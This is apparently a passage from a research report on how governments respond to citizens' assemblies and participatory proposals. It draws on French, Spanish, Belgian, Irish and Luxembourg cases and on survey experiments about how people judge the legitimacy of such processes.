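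All these percentages weight proposals equally, so a duty to renovate badly insulated homes counts the same as a requirement to publish information. The estimate that the bill would achieve half to two-thirds of the emissions target is in some ways more informative, though it comes from the government and reveals little about social justice. A count also can't show what would have happened without the convention. The most useful finding by Averchenkova and colleagues on this question is that several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention took them up. This is some evidence against the sceptic's claim that authorities carry out only what they already wanted, although a government may have wanted a measure without saying so.

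### Members who marked the government

In February 2021, before parliament debated the bill, the organisers recalled the members to assess the government's response, as the prime minister's original letter had provided. The technical and legal advisers told members how closely the government had followed each measure, and members then gave the response marks out of ten.

Members gave the follow-up as a whole an average mark of 3.3. They gave 2.5 for the likelihood that the government's decisions would meet the 40% target fairly, and none of the six groups of proposals reached a pass mark of five, as Natura Sciences reported. Around 20 members gave zero on many questions, regardless of how fully the government had adopted the measure, so some of the marks were probably a protest. But protest doesn't fully explain the low overall average. Even if 20 of the 96 ballots counted on that question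 were zeros, the rest would average only about 4.2. The same members gave 7.6 to the ability of citizens' assemblies in general to improve democratic life.

Members had a platform that most assemblies lack, because the media had followed the convention closely and about a dozen members had become public figures. One of them, Benoit Baubry, told French radio that the bill was "not ambitious enough" and called on members of parliament to act, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. Others founded an association to monitor what became of the proposals. At least six joined political parties and stood for election, and DW described another, previously uninterested in politics, who planned to run as an independent. The state also recalled the members, in effect funding another meeting at which its critics could publish a verdict on it.

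There is little sign that this changed the law. A bad mark has no formal consequence, and it can hurt a government only if people outside the assembly care that their fellow citizens were ignored. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether they do.

### A public that liked the measures and doubted the process

Giraudet and colleagues also surveyed about 1,000 people in spring 2020, before the convention published its proposals, and another 1,000 that autumn. More than 65% supported each of the measures that members had considered for a referendum. Support was about the same in both surveys, even though the proposals were by then a subject of public debate.

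Only 22% of respondents knew of the convention in the spring, and 42% in the autumn. Most supporters of the measures therefore can't have been relying on trust in the members, as some voters in British Columbia seem to have done, and were probably judging the measures by their descriptions. Majorities like these often shrink during a campaign, when opponents explain the costs, so it is far from certain that the measures would have won a referendum.

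In the autumn, 74% of those who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative. Many respondents also expected the government to adopt only the measures it liked, or regarded the convention as a publicity operation. Members had done little to involve outsiders. The convention received about 3,400 ideas through its website, but members made little use of them, partly because they already had too much to read.

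Views of assemblies in general were mixed. Only 28% in the autumn were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, yet 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws. These answers are hard to reconcile unless many people trusted parliament even less, or wanted a check on it and didn't much mind who exercised it.

### The end-of-life convention

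From December 2022 to April 2023, the second convention's 184 members considered whether the rules on the end of life met people's needs or should change. About three-quarters voted to allow some form of assisted dying. Organisers had avoided asking citizens to write law, so ministers and parliament were left to decide how to turn that answer into a statute.

They took more than three years. The government introduced a bill in April 2024, but Macron dissolved the National Assembly that June, before it passed. A bill from members of parliament eventually became law instead. The Senate rejected it three times, and a joint committee of both houses failed to find a compromise. On 15 July 2026 the National Assembly, which has the last word, adopted it by 291 votes to 241 with 29 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026).

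The law applies to adults who have a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage, whose suffering is unbearable or resists treatment, and who can express a free and informed wish. A doctor decides after consulting a panel of professionals, and the patient must confirm the request after at least two days. Patients must normally take the lethal substance themselves, but a doctor or nurse may administer it if they are physically unable to. Health workers can refuse to take part.

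Right-wing and far-right parliamentarians tried to force a referendum, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled on 17 June 2026 that the subject fell outside the procedure they had used (LCP's *Fin de vie* (2026)). On 14 August the Council upheld the law with some reservations, and Macron said its decision completed "an exemplary democratic debate" (RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026)). He signed the law on 18 August. It still needed several decrees before patients could use it, and officials were aiming for early 2027 (24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026)). The content of those decrees matters, given what happened to the flight ban.

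### Broad mandates, costly measures and unenforceable promises

The convention on assisted dying had more modest instructions than the climate convention, but it came closer to getting what it asked for. One explanation is that the climate convention had a broader mandate. With 149 proposals, a government can adopt dozens, drop the most inconvenient and still point to a long list of achievements. A single question about assisted dying leaves less room for this, because parliament must either allow the practice or not.

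But part of the difference comes from how people measure success. The climate convention produced precise texts, so anyone could see when a ministry changed four hours to two and a half. The end-of-life convention gave a more general answer, which many different laws could have satisfied. Precise drafting therefore makes an assembly's influence look smaller, even though Averchenkova and colleagues found that detailed proposals did better with the government. An assembly could raise its measured success by asking for less or by wording its proposals more vaguely.

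Cost is another likely reason. The climate measures would have required billions of euros a year and imposed duties on airlines, advertisers and property owners, who could lobby against them. Assisted dying divided parliament on moral grounds but threatened no large industry. In Font and colleagues' Spanish cases, too, expensive proposals were less likely to survive. The two French conventions can't show how much cost mattered by itself, because the climate convention also had the broader mandate.

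Macron's preferences further complicate the comparison. Legislation on assisted dying was a commitment of his second term, so the convention may have helped him do something he already intended. But his support wasn't enough to pass it. The proposal survived the dissolution because a majority of the National Assembly supported it, though no promise to the convention obliged them to. The climate proposals had a stronger promise behind them and a president in a stronger position in parliament, but they lacked a majority willing to accept the burdens they would impose.

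No court could have made Macron keep his promise to the climate convention, and he could not have kept all of it alone, because changing the constitution required the Senate's agreement. British Columbia's government made a narrower promise, to put one proposal to a vote on a fixed date, and anyone could tell whether it had done so. Macron's promise to pass on proposals "without filter" was so vague that he could claim to have kept it even though members gave his government 3.3 out of ten. Giraudet and colleagues recommend that governments state openly, before an assembly begins, how they may respond to its proposals. For the climate convention, this would have meant telling members in October 2019 that ministries would rewrite their texts. Members might then have thought differently about a referendum, which was the only way their measures could have bypassed the ministries, if Macron had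 agreed to hold one.

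## What predicts uptake across many cases

The assemblies in Ireland, British Columbia and France attracted researchers partly because they were unusual. Most public participation is local, and much of it ends in modest requests, such as repaving a section of road. A study that follows hundreds of these requests can reveal patterns in which ones authorities carry out, and those patterns are hard to see in a few famous cases.

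### The fate of 571 local proposals

In *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes*, Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith (2016) followed proposals in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. They started from lists of 809 participation exercises by Spanish local and regional governments and kept those that had produced proposals between the local elections of 2007 and 2011. From these they sampled 40, chosen to include large and small municipalities, and places with much or little experience of participation. One had no available records. Some of the other 39 had produced more than 100 proposals, so they took at most 20 from each at random. This gave them 611 proposals from 25 municipalities.

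In 2014, three to seven years after the exercises, the researchers looked for evidence of what had happened to each proposal. They read official documents, press reports and participants' blogs, and did 162 interviews with officials, politicians and participants. They excluded proposals on which important informants contradicted each other, which left 571.

Most of these exercises were not lottery-based assemblies. Fourteen were strategic planning exercises, on subjects such as education or the local economy. Eight were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum of public money. Another eight were permanent bodies, mostly advisory councils, and nine were temporary, such as one-off consultations. The results therefore apply to citizens' assemblies only by analogy. A town council faces much the same choices about a list of requests whoever wrote it. But a lottery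 might give the list extra standing, which the study could not measure.

Authorities fully implemented 36% of the proposals whose outcome the researchers could establish. They modified or partly implemented about 32%, and rejected or abandoned about 32%. In four of the 39 exercises, the authority carried out every sampled proposal, and in three it fully implemented none. In the other 32 it carried out only some, so most of the variation to explain is within single exercises.

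To explain it, Font and colleagues used a multilevel ordered logistic regression. The model is "ordered" because it treats the three outcomes as steps, from rejection through partial to full implementation, and estimates how each characteristic changes a proposal's odds of getting past each step. It is "multilevel" because proposals from the same exercise share an organiser and a council, so 20 proposals from one town tell researchers less than 20 from different towns. For proposal *i* from exercise *j*, and step *k*, the model is:

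log [P(outcome above *k*) / P(outcome at or below *k*)] = βx*ᵢⱼ* + γz*ⱼ* + u*ⱼ* − c*ₖ*

In this equation, x stands for the proposal's characteristics, z for those of the exercise and the municipality, u for anything else distinctive about the exercise, and c for the height of the step. The table gives the predicted chances for the characteristics that made a detectable difference.

| Change in the proposal or exercise | Chance of rejection | Chance of full implementation |
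|---|---|---|
| Full support from both politicians and officials: no → yes | 50% → 20% | 17% → 46% |
| Cost: high → low | 44% → 21% | 24% → 49% |
| Challenges existing policy or practice: yes → no | 40% → 24% | 26% → 42% |
| Outside funding available: no → yes | 36% → 21% | 31% → 49% |
| Quality features of the exercise: none → all three | 44% → 23% | 24% → 45% |
| Participatory budget: no → yes | 36% → 19% | 30% → 51% |

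### Cost, prior support and prior commitment

Support within the authority was the strongest predictor. A proposal that the governing politicians and the responsible officials both fully supported had about five times the odds of a better outcome, other things being equal. Font and colleagues conclude that authorities listen selectively and that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any participation exercise.

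This supports the sceptic's claim that authorities carry out what they already wanted, but only as a tendency. Proposals without full support from both groups still had a 50% chance of at least partial implementation. Some of those proposals had the backing of one group, however, so not all of them were unwelcome.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers relied heavily on people's memories. Interviewees usually judged whether a proposal had challenged existing policy, and they did so years later, when many knew the outcome. An official who saw a footpath completed may wrongly remember backing it from the start. Memory is less likely to distort the cost figures, although the researchers had to estimate them for 91 proposals. Leaving those proposals out did not change the results.

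The predictors that describe the proposal and the authority do not depend on who wrote the proposal. If they also hold for decisions about AI values, simulating the public more accurately would do little to increase uptake, because accuracy does not make a recommendation cheaper to carry out or more welcome to the company that receives it.

The design of the exercise also mattered. Font and colleagues scored quality by counting how many of three features an exercise had, namely facilitators, outside consultants and good information for participants. When they tested the features separately, only information had a statistically significant effect. Better-informed participants may make better proposals, but Font and colleagues favour the explanation that an authority that has spent money on a careful exercise has already committed itself to taking the results seriously. If they are right, a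 process that costs almost nothing would lose part of this advantage even if its proposals were just as good.

Participatory budgets commit the authority more strongly, because it sets the money aside before it knows what people will ask for. Residents often monitor the work too. British Columbia's government similarly gave up some of its discretion in advance by promising a referendum. Strategic plans give officials more chances to intervene, since experts often screen the proposals after the public has finished. But strategic plans run for longer, and some proposals that looked abandoned in 2014 may have gone ahead later.

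France's climate convention suggested that a long list of proposals makes it easier for a government to choose the convenient ones. The Spanish evidence moderately supports this. Exercises with more proposals had worse outcomes, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual level only when the researchers excluded participatory budgets.

The researchers detected no effect from a municipality's population, income per person, region, earlier experience of participation or governing party's ideology, or from whether it had a formal participation plan. But with only 25 municipalities, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated difference between the smallest and largest municipalities was slightly bigger than the estimated effect of quality, but much less certain. All 25 shared one national legal system, so the study can't show whether rules such as Ireland's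 compulsory referendums on constitutional change affect uptake.

Font and colleagues think they may have overstated the authorities' record. Badly organised exercises often leave no documents, so they were less likely to be on the original lists. Local officials also supplied much of the information. Most of the proposals were small, such as a walking trail. The model predicts that authorities would carry out a smaller share of more challenging proposals, and most proposals from national assemblies are more challenging than these.

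### The OECD's implementation figures

The best-known figures for lottery-based processes are more encouraging. In the OECD's 2020 study, Chwalisz found data on implementation for 55 processes. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of them, every recommendation in 36%, and none in six cases (11%). These figures are not directly comparable with the Spanish ones, which count proposals. The OECD figures count processes, so a jury with three recommendations has the same weight as an assembly with a hundred.

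The 55 processes are only about a fifth of the 289 in the OECD's database. Across all 289, the share in which authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations could be anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, rather than 76%, depending on how many of the other 234 cases met that threshold. The true figure is probably not close to either extreme, but the range cannot be narrowed from the data alone. The missing cases may well have gone worse, because an authority that has acted on a jury's advice has more reason to publicise it.

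Even complete data would not give a general success rate, because Chwalisz included a process only if a public authority had initiated it and decision-makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. The database therefore excludes assemblies that charities or universities organised in the hope that a government would listen, as well as any whose authority made no such commitment.

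Chwalisz suggests that authorities tend to act on informed and considered proposals because the advice is sensible. But the 55 cases can't show whether authorities acted on advice because it was good or because they welcomed it, and Chwalisz calls for more research on whether they cherry-pick.

Some of the OECD's examples also do not clearly separate accepting a recommendation from implementing it. In 2014 a panel of 43 randomly selected residents advised the city of Melbourne on a ten-year financial plan worth 5 billion Australian dollars. The study gives the council's acceptance rate as 10 of the panel's 11 recommendations, or 91%, in one passage and as 95% of the proposals in another. The council set a high standard by printing the recommendations in the panel's own words and explaining its decisions. Still, both percentages refer to a ten-year plan that a later council could have changed.

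### Two climate assemblies in Britain

The authority that agrees to respond to an assembly is not always the one that can act on its recommendations. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. These committees examine the government's work and can press ministers for answers, but they do not make policy. Even if they endorsed every recommendation, they would still have to persuade a government that had not commissioned the assembly.

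Recruiters for Climate Assembly UK balanced its members by concern about climate change as well as by the usual demographic traits. A quota for attitudes, which the French convention lacked, makes it harder for ministers to dismiss an assembly as a gathering of enthusiasts. But Chwalisz warns that extra steps to correct the balance may make people suspect organisers of manipulation. It is also unclear whether each attitude should have equal numbers of members or numbers that match its share of the population.

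Scotland's climate assembly had a firmer link to the government because a 2019 act of the Scottish Parliament required ministers to set it up and publish a response within six months of receiving its report. The assembly made 81 recommendations in June 2021, and ministers responded that December. The law secured a timely response, which Ireland's government often failed to give its constitutional convention. But it did not require ministers to adopt anything, so the response alone puts the recommendations only on the lowest rung of the ladder of uptake.

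### Tracing a measure back to an assembly

Researchers usually measure an assembly's effect by comparing the text of its recommendations with later laws and plans. This is quick enough to use on many cases, but a policy may match a recommendation for other reasons, as happened after the Canadian energy poll. In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) used a citizens' panel in Brussels to test ways to make the method more reliable.

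Organisers selected the panel's 40 residents by stratified lottery. The panel met for four days in the autumn of 2017 and made 74 recommendations for Good Move, the region's ten-year transport plan. Vrydagh compared these with the first version of the plan, which the regional government adopted in April 2019. On a simple yes-or-no comparison, 48 of the recommendations, or 65%, matched the plan. When Vrydagh separated full from partial matches, 32 recommendations, or 43%, matched fully. In one partial match, the panel wanted to replace parking spaces with trees, and the plan mentioned the idea without setting a target or providing any means to carry it out.

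Vrydagh then looked at what the authority had wanted before the panel met, using the governing coalition's 2014 agreement and the election programme of the transport minister's party. A recommendation could repeat something in these documents, add to it, or introduce something new. It could also contradict them, but none of the 74 did.

| Relation to the earlier agenda | Recommendations | Full match | Partial match | No match |
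|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already on it | 31 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Added to it | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New | 30 | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The plan fully adopted about 65% of the recommendations that were already on the agenda, compared with 23% of the new ones. Only seven of the 74 recommendations were both new and fully adopted, so the uptake rate is 65% on the simplest count but less than 10% on the count most relevant to influence. The pattern resembles the Spanish one, although Vrydagh used documents from before the panel, rather than people's memories, to establish what the authority had wanted.

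Vrydagh also interviewed seven people who had worked on the panel or its follow-up. An official who helped to write the plan said the panel had offered no new ideas. Even the seven new recommendations may therefore have been familiar to the transport experts, whose intentions did not appear in any party programme. The panel may have had almost no influence on the plan's content.

Yet the same people thought the panel had mattered a lot. Transport was a bitter subject in Brussels, the press covered motorists' objections heavily, and the transport administration was widely distrusted. Officials took the panel's report as a sign that a silent majority supported their plan to reduce car use. They could tell politicians that the ideas came from ordinary residents as well as experts, which helped the plan get through negotiations within the government. Comparing texts cannot detect this kind of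 influence, because the panel helped the plan survive without changing its content.

Interviews can also explain why an authority altered a proposal. The panel wanted a toll on drivers entering Brussels that residents would not pay. A member of the minister's staff said European law ruled out charging only outsiders, and an official added that residents' short car journeys were part of the problem. The planners therefore replaced the toll with a per-kilometre charge for everyone. In the comparison, Vrydagh recorded a partial match, which could look like cherry-picking to someone who did not know the reasons. But officials have an interest in giving respectable reasons, and Vrydagh accepts that it would take further research to establish whether these were sincere.

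### Selected questions, existing plans and missing failures

Even a careful reconstruction of one case cannot show what would have happened without the assembly. Researchers can compare places or issues that had an assembly with similar ones that did not, but authorities choose which questions to refer, and this can bias the comparison in either direction. Chwalisz found that the vast majority of processes were one-off events that began because politicians or officials wanted them. Uptake will be high if an authority picks questions on which it is ready to act, whatever its assemblies do, and may be low if it refers only its most intractable disputes, even if its assemblies are influential. Differences in uptake between governments may therefore reflect their choice of topics more than their respect for citizens.

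Fixed rules for when assemblies are convened would give researchers better comparisons. Some governments have created permanent bodies, such as the citizens' council that sets the agenda for assemblies in the German-speaking region of Belgium. A law can also require a deliberative process before certain decisions, or allow citizens to demand one by collecting signatures. If a threshold of signatures triggered an assembly, researchers could compare petitions that just reached it with petitions that just missed it, because the authority would not have chosen which ones led to an assembly.

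Existing plans and trends are another source of error. The OECD's study credits a 2014 citizens' jury on road safety in South Australia with helping to cut fatal and serious injuries by 28% from their peak in 2012. That comparison starts two years before the jury met, in an unusually bad year, after which numbers often fall without any change in policy. The jury's measures may have helped, but the figure does not show how much.

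Finally, successful assemblies leave more evidence than failed ones. Of 89 processes for which Chwalisz had information on evaluation, 67% had surveyed their participants, 17% had received an academic analysis and only 7% an independent evaluation. Participants can say whether the moderators were fair, but a survey on the last day comes too early to record what the authority did. Lucy Parry, a researcher on deliberative democracy, argues in *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* (ed. Curato, 2022) that studying failures would help people understand what these processes are for and how they fit into politics.

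Reviews of the literature inherit this imbalance. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, from an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, draws 19 findings from 66 studies in 24 countries. It concludes that assemblies can broaden legislators' perspectives, get around political deadlock and give governments a mandate for action on long-term problems. At least three studies support each finding, which is reasonable evidence that such effects occur but weak evidence of how often, because three successes would be enough to support a finding even if thirty other assemblies had changed nothing. People Powered also reports consistent benefits for people who only hear about an assembly, a more confident view than van der Does and Jacquet took.

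Research on making mini-publics a lasting part of government has similar limits, since much of it relies on interviews and documents from European cases. It suggests that a government can establish assemblies with a law and a budget, but that they become a normal part of politics only when officials expect to use their advice and the public expects officials to do so. Legal status may encourage these expectations but doesn't guarantee them, and an assembly with a permanent office but little effect on policy could weaken them.

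The Spanish researchers reduced the problem of missing failures by sampling from lists of exercises, regardless of what had happened to the proposals, and then tracing each proposal. Others could do the same for citizens' assemblies if governments published every recommendation, their position on it beforehand, and what they did about it afterwards.

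## When people outside an assembly accept its result

People who like a decision tend to accept it however it was made, so research on perceived legitimacy concentrates on those who opposed the decision and have to live with it. Survey experiments can test whether hearing about an assembly changes people's views, because the researchers choose at random who reads about an assembly and what they are told happens to its advice. The polls in Ireland and British Columbia could not test this.

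### Losing with and without an assembly

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) surveyed 1,309 Irish adults online in December 2020 and January 2021. They described a universal basic income plan under which the state would pay every adult €200 a week, abolish most other benefits and raise taxes to cover the cost. Respondents said whether they supported the plan, then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided the matter, in which the decision always went against their view.

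A third of respondents read that no citizens' assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had taken their side, and a third that an assembly had opposed them. Half of each group read that parliament made the final decision, and the other half that voters made it in a referendum. Respondents then rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. When parliament decided without an assembly, the averages were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance, which means many people on the losing side were fairly willing to accept the decision.

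| Change in the account | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly took part and its advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly took part and its advice did not prevail | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Voters decided instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly helped, but less than giving everyone a vote. Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind more when politicians overruled an assembly than when voters did, but detected no difference. The benefits of an assembly came from respondents who rated their trust in politicians at five or less out of ten. Among those with more trust, an assembly made no difference, even when its advice prevailed. The effect did not seem to depend on how important people thought the issue was or how strongly they felt about it.

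Because respondents always lost, any assembly whose advice was followed had also disagreed with them. The half-point gap in fairness between the two kinds of assembly may therefore not come only from whether the authority followed the advice. Learning that a group of informed citizens reached the opposite conclusion might itself make a loss easier to accept. Respondents probably weren't simply persuaded, since they were no more likely to change their minds about basic income in one group than in another, but they could have conceded that the other side had a case while keeping their own view.

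Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien had earlier found effects of similar size in the Netherlands, in scenarios where parliament always followed the assembly. The basic result therefore does not depend on Ireland's unusual experience with assemblies.

### When the authority ignores the advice

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) examines the same problem in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In June and July 2020, 3,102 members of an online panel ranked eight transport measures and then read an invented newspaper article. In most versions, the Flemish government had asked 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport, and the citizens had recommended two of the eight measures. The government then adopted both, replaced one, or replaced both. Two comparison groups read that the government had decided without an assembly,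 either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

Compared with deciding after internal discussion, adopting both of the assembly's recommendations raised the government's perceived fairness by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, and adopting neither lowered it by the same amount. Willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.45 when the government adopted both and fell by 0.53 when it adopted neither. General trust in the government did not rise detectably when it adopted both, but fell by 0.24 when it adopted neither.

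Adopting one of the two recommendations also left people less satisfied than having no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this finding as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption was the usual outcome in the Spanish participation exercises. Still, dropping one recommendation out of two is more noticeable than dropping a few from a list of 149, and the experiment can't show how people would react to a long list.

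An older laboratory game suggests why asking for advice and then ignoring it might do harm. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse had one person divide $20 with another, always keeping $17 and giving away $3. Recipients who had been able to say something beforehand thought the divider less fair than those who had not. Being asked may have raised their expectations, which made the $3 feel like a snub.

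When an authority ignored an assembly's advice, people in the Irish experiment still thought the process somewhat fairer than one with no assembly, while people in the Flemish experiment thought it less fair. One possible reason is that the ignored assembly in the Irish account had taken the respondent's side, so respondents at least knew that somebody had argued for their view. The Flemish assembly's recommendations were drawn at random, and the government that rejected them had convened the assembly. The designs differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. But both experiments found that people prefer an authority that follows the advice to one that does not.

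Neither experiment tested a refusal with reasons, the lowest rung of the ladder of uptake. Van Dijk and Lefevere call for research on which explanations people would find acceptable. Germann and colleagues say no study shows how people react when an authority ignores one assembly after another. They suspect that this could cause a backlash even if a single refusal does not.

### An assembly that does not mirror the public

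The first Irish experiment reminded respondents that an assembly's members are chosen at random. It did not tell them that most people decline the invitation, or that a small random group can differ from the population by chance. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) tested what happens when people learn that an assembly is unbalanced. In late 2022, 1,308 Irish residents read about the same basic income plan. In every version, Parliament made the final decision, followed the assembly if there was one, and decided against the respondent's preference.

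Some respondents read that the assembly closely matched the population. Others read exact figures showing that it had too many university graduates, or too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent. The table compares each version with a decision made by parliament alone.

| Composition of the assembly | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
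| Graduates over-represented by 5 percentage points | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Graduates over-represented by 20 points | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposing side over-represented by 5 points | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Opposing side over-represented by 20 points | −0.01 | −0.01 |

These figures are on a shorter scale than those from the first Irish experiment, so they look smaller. A gain of 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary, compared with 37% for the fairness gain in the earlier experiment from an assembly whose advice prevailed. Telling people explicitly that the assembly mirrored the population may account for some of the increase.

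An imbalance of five points cut the gain roughly in half, and chance alone can easily produce an imbalance that large. If a population is evenly divided on an issue, the standard error of the share on one side in a random group of 100 is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. Even if everyone accepted the invitation, more than a third of such groups would be off by at least five points. In practice, Germann notes that only 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000, a citizen-led assembly in 2011, agreed to attend, and only 70% of those selected turned up. In Lisbon, where organisers did not stratify the selection, members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*.

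Organisers can correct an imbalance of opinion with a quota for attitudes, as Climate Assembly UK did, but few do. Germann's results suggest that skipping the quota is risky, because a large imbalance of opinion was the only kind that removed the whole gain. Graduates and non-graduates reacted in much the same way to an excess of graduates, so people did not simply prefer an assembly tilted towards their own group.

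Outside an experiment, few people see such figures. The Irish assembly of 2016–18 had too many graduates and middle-class members, but the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance. *Fair Enough?* describes a more realistic test, based on Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly. Researchers gave each member of a panel of 2,250 residents either one true fact about the assembly's composition or none. One fact was that 40% of assembly members had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. Another was that 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population.

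None of the six facts detectably changed people's average willingness to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one, but some had effects within smaller groups. People who had been sceptical or undecided about assemblies became half a point more accepting, on a scale of 0 to 10, when they learned that the assembly's share of Luxembourg nationals matched the population's. Some imbalances made people who had been favourable less accepting. The researchers compared many groups, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

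The Irish result may differ because respondents there were asked right after reading about a specific decision that went against them, while those in Luxembourg were asked about recommendations in general, before the assembly had made any. An unbalanced membership may matter most to people looking for a reason to reject a result.

### Members who seem "like me"

In March 2019, 49 people met in Belfast for a day to discuss whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom and join a united Ireland, and what form a change might take. Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020), in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, described this meeting to a representative sample of the population. People who thought the participants were like them were more likely to regard the process as legitimate. So were people who thought politicians were unlike them, which suggests that they were comparing the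 assembly with decisions made by politicians rather than with an ideal.

Pow and colleagues also expected people to care most about the trait relevant to the issue, such as age for pensions or sex for abortion, and found support for this. They use "similarity" to cover shared experience and the knowledge that one could have been a member oneself, as well as demographic traits.

Van Dijk, Pow and Marien write in *How minipublics can help democracy*, a summary for general readers, that seeing members as "people like them" evokes support. The survey shows only that the two are correlated. People who already like the idea of an assembly may think warmly of its members and so see them as similar to themselves. The same weakness affects the finding that British Columbians who saw assembly members as ordinary people were more likely to vote Yes.

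Randomized experiments give less support to the idea that people accept an assembly because its members resemble them. In the Luxembourg experiment, people did not become more accepting when they learned that their own group was fairly represented. The clearest reaction came from highly educated respondents, whose acceptance fell by 0.94 points when they learned that the assembly had too few members with little education, people unlike themselves. Matching members to the population may therefore reassure people because it seems fair to everyone, whether or not they look for members like themselves.

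### When people dislike the recommendation

After Luxembourg's assembly reported, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, asked 1,777 residents about five of its 56 recommendations. These were to reduce livestock numbers, promote vegetarian meals, lower speed limits, and tax heavy fossil fuel use by households and by companies. None was popular, and residents' average willingness to see them implemented was 4.0 on a scale of 0 to 10.

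Each additional point of agreement with the recommendations was associated with 0.88 points more willingness to see them implemented. Across the whole sample, people's opinion of assemblies as a procedure made no detectable difference. But people who disliked the recommendations were more willing to accept them if they thought that assemblies were fair and that ordinary citizens could deliberate.

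The dominance of agreement with the policy is partly an artefact, because "do you agree with this policy?" and "would you accept its implementation?" are nearly the same question, and respondents answered one shortly after the other. The finding about people who disliked the policies is also open to doubt, because the survey compared people who already held different views of assemblies. Trusting people may give more favourable answers about both assemblies and acceptance. The pattern held when Paulis and colleagues used opinions of assemblies recorded months earlier, so respondents cannot have based those opinions on the recommendations.

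The Flemish experiment can separate the two influences better, because the researchers knew how each respondent had ranked the measures. When the government followed the assembly's advice, people thought the process was fairer, whether or not they liked the measures adopted. But following the advice did not detectably increase acceptance among those who got the measures they liked least. Nor did ignoring it detectably reduce acceptance among those who were very pleased with the measures the government chose instead. Apparently, whether people accept a result does not always depend on whether they think the process was fair.

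### Blind deference and informed judgement

Surveys of this kind measure perceived legitimacy. Cristina Lafont's objection to mini-publics concerns normative legitimacy, and it would stand even if every respondent approved of assemblies. As Pow and colleagues summarise her 2019 book, Lafont argues that all citizens in a democracy should be able to see the laws they live under as their own. She objects to the usual case for assemblies, which is that their members mirror the public, so their conclusion is what everyone would have concluded after the same study and discussion. Study and discussion change the members' minds, so by the end they think more like experts than like the people they were chosen to resemble, and a majority of them may hold a view that most citizens reject.

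A citizen who took no part in the assembly has no particular reason to adopt its conclusion. They have not examined the evidence, cannot vote the members out, and do not know whether the members who prevailed share their values and interests. If the conclusion is binding, they have to obey people they have no control over, which Lafont calls blind deference.

Pow and colleagues reply that trust need not be blind if it rests on who the members are. They argue that people can form a bond with members they see as like themselves, and withdraw it if they stop feeling represented. They even write that "there is no greater form of control than being able to determine one's feelings". This claim is the weakest part of the reply, because an elected politician who loses people's trust can lose office, while an assembly member has usually finished serving by then, and the recommendation stays the same.

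A better reply is to give the assembly an advisory role. It can publish its findings and the arguments on each side, and other citizens can use them to make up their own minds before voters or an elected parliament decide. The Oregon panel did this when it wrote a statement for voters on a ballot measure. Lafont accepts this use because her objection is to assemblies that decide in place of the public, not to those that help the public deliberate. But if people hear only the recommendation and not the reasons for it, an advisory assembly can invite deference too.

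The experiments are difficult to use against Lafont, because she asks whether people should defer to an assembly and the experiments show only that many people are willing to. The Irish and Flemish scenarios described how the members were chosen, how they worked and what they recommended, but gave none of their arguments. Respondents who rated the process as fairer were therefore crediting a conclusion without having seen the reasons for it.

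Most people seem to think that assemblies should not make the final decision. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports one conjoint experiment, run in the United States, Ireland and Finland in 2022. Respondents evaluated hypothetical assemblies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People found assemblies moderately attractive but were reluctant to let them make binding decisions or operate separately from existing institutions. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large membership or a clear majority behind each recommendation.

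The results were almost identical in the three countries, although Finns trust their politicians far more than Americans do and Ireland has much more experience with assemblies. People were more open to giving mini-publics real power if they had taken part in one, or if they trusted other citizens but not politicians. Even so, most people wanted assemblies to advise or complement elected bodies.

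This is in tension with the finding that people object when an authority rejects an assembly's advice. Perhaps they want assemblies only to advise, but governments to follow the advice. Goldberg and colleagues suggest instead that people automatically say yes when asked whether politicians should listen to citizens. If so, experiments that vary only the authority's response to the advice may exaggerate how much people care about that response.

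### From a short scenario to real politics

*Mini-publics and the public* points out that experiments don't show what will happen in the "messy real public sphere". The most obvious difference is that everyone in an experiment hears about the assembly. If only the 42% who knew of France's climate convention in autumn 2020 had shown a gain as large as the Irish one of 0.96, the average gain across the population would have been about 0.4.

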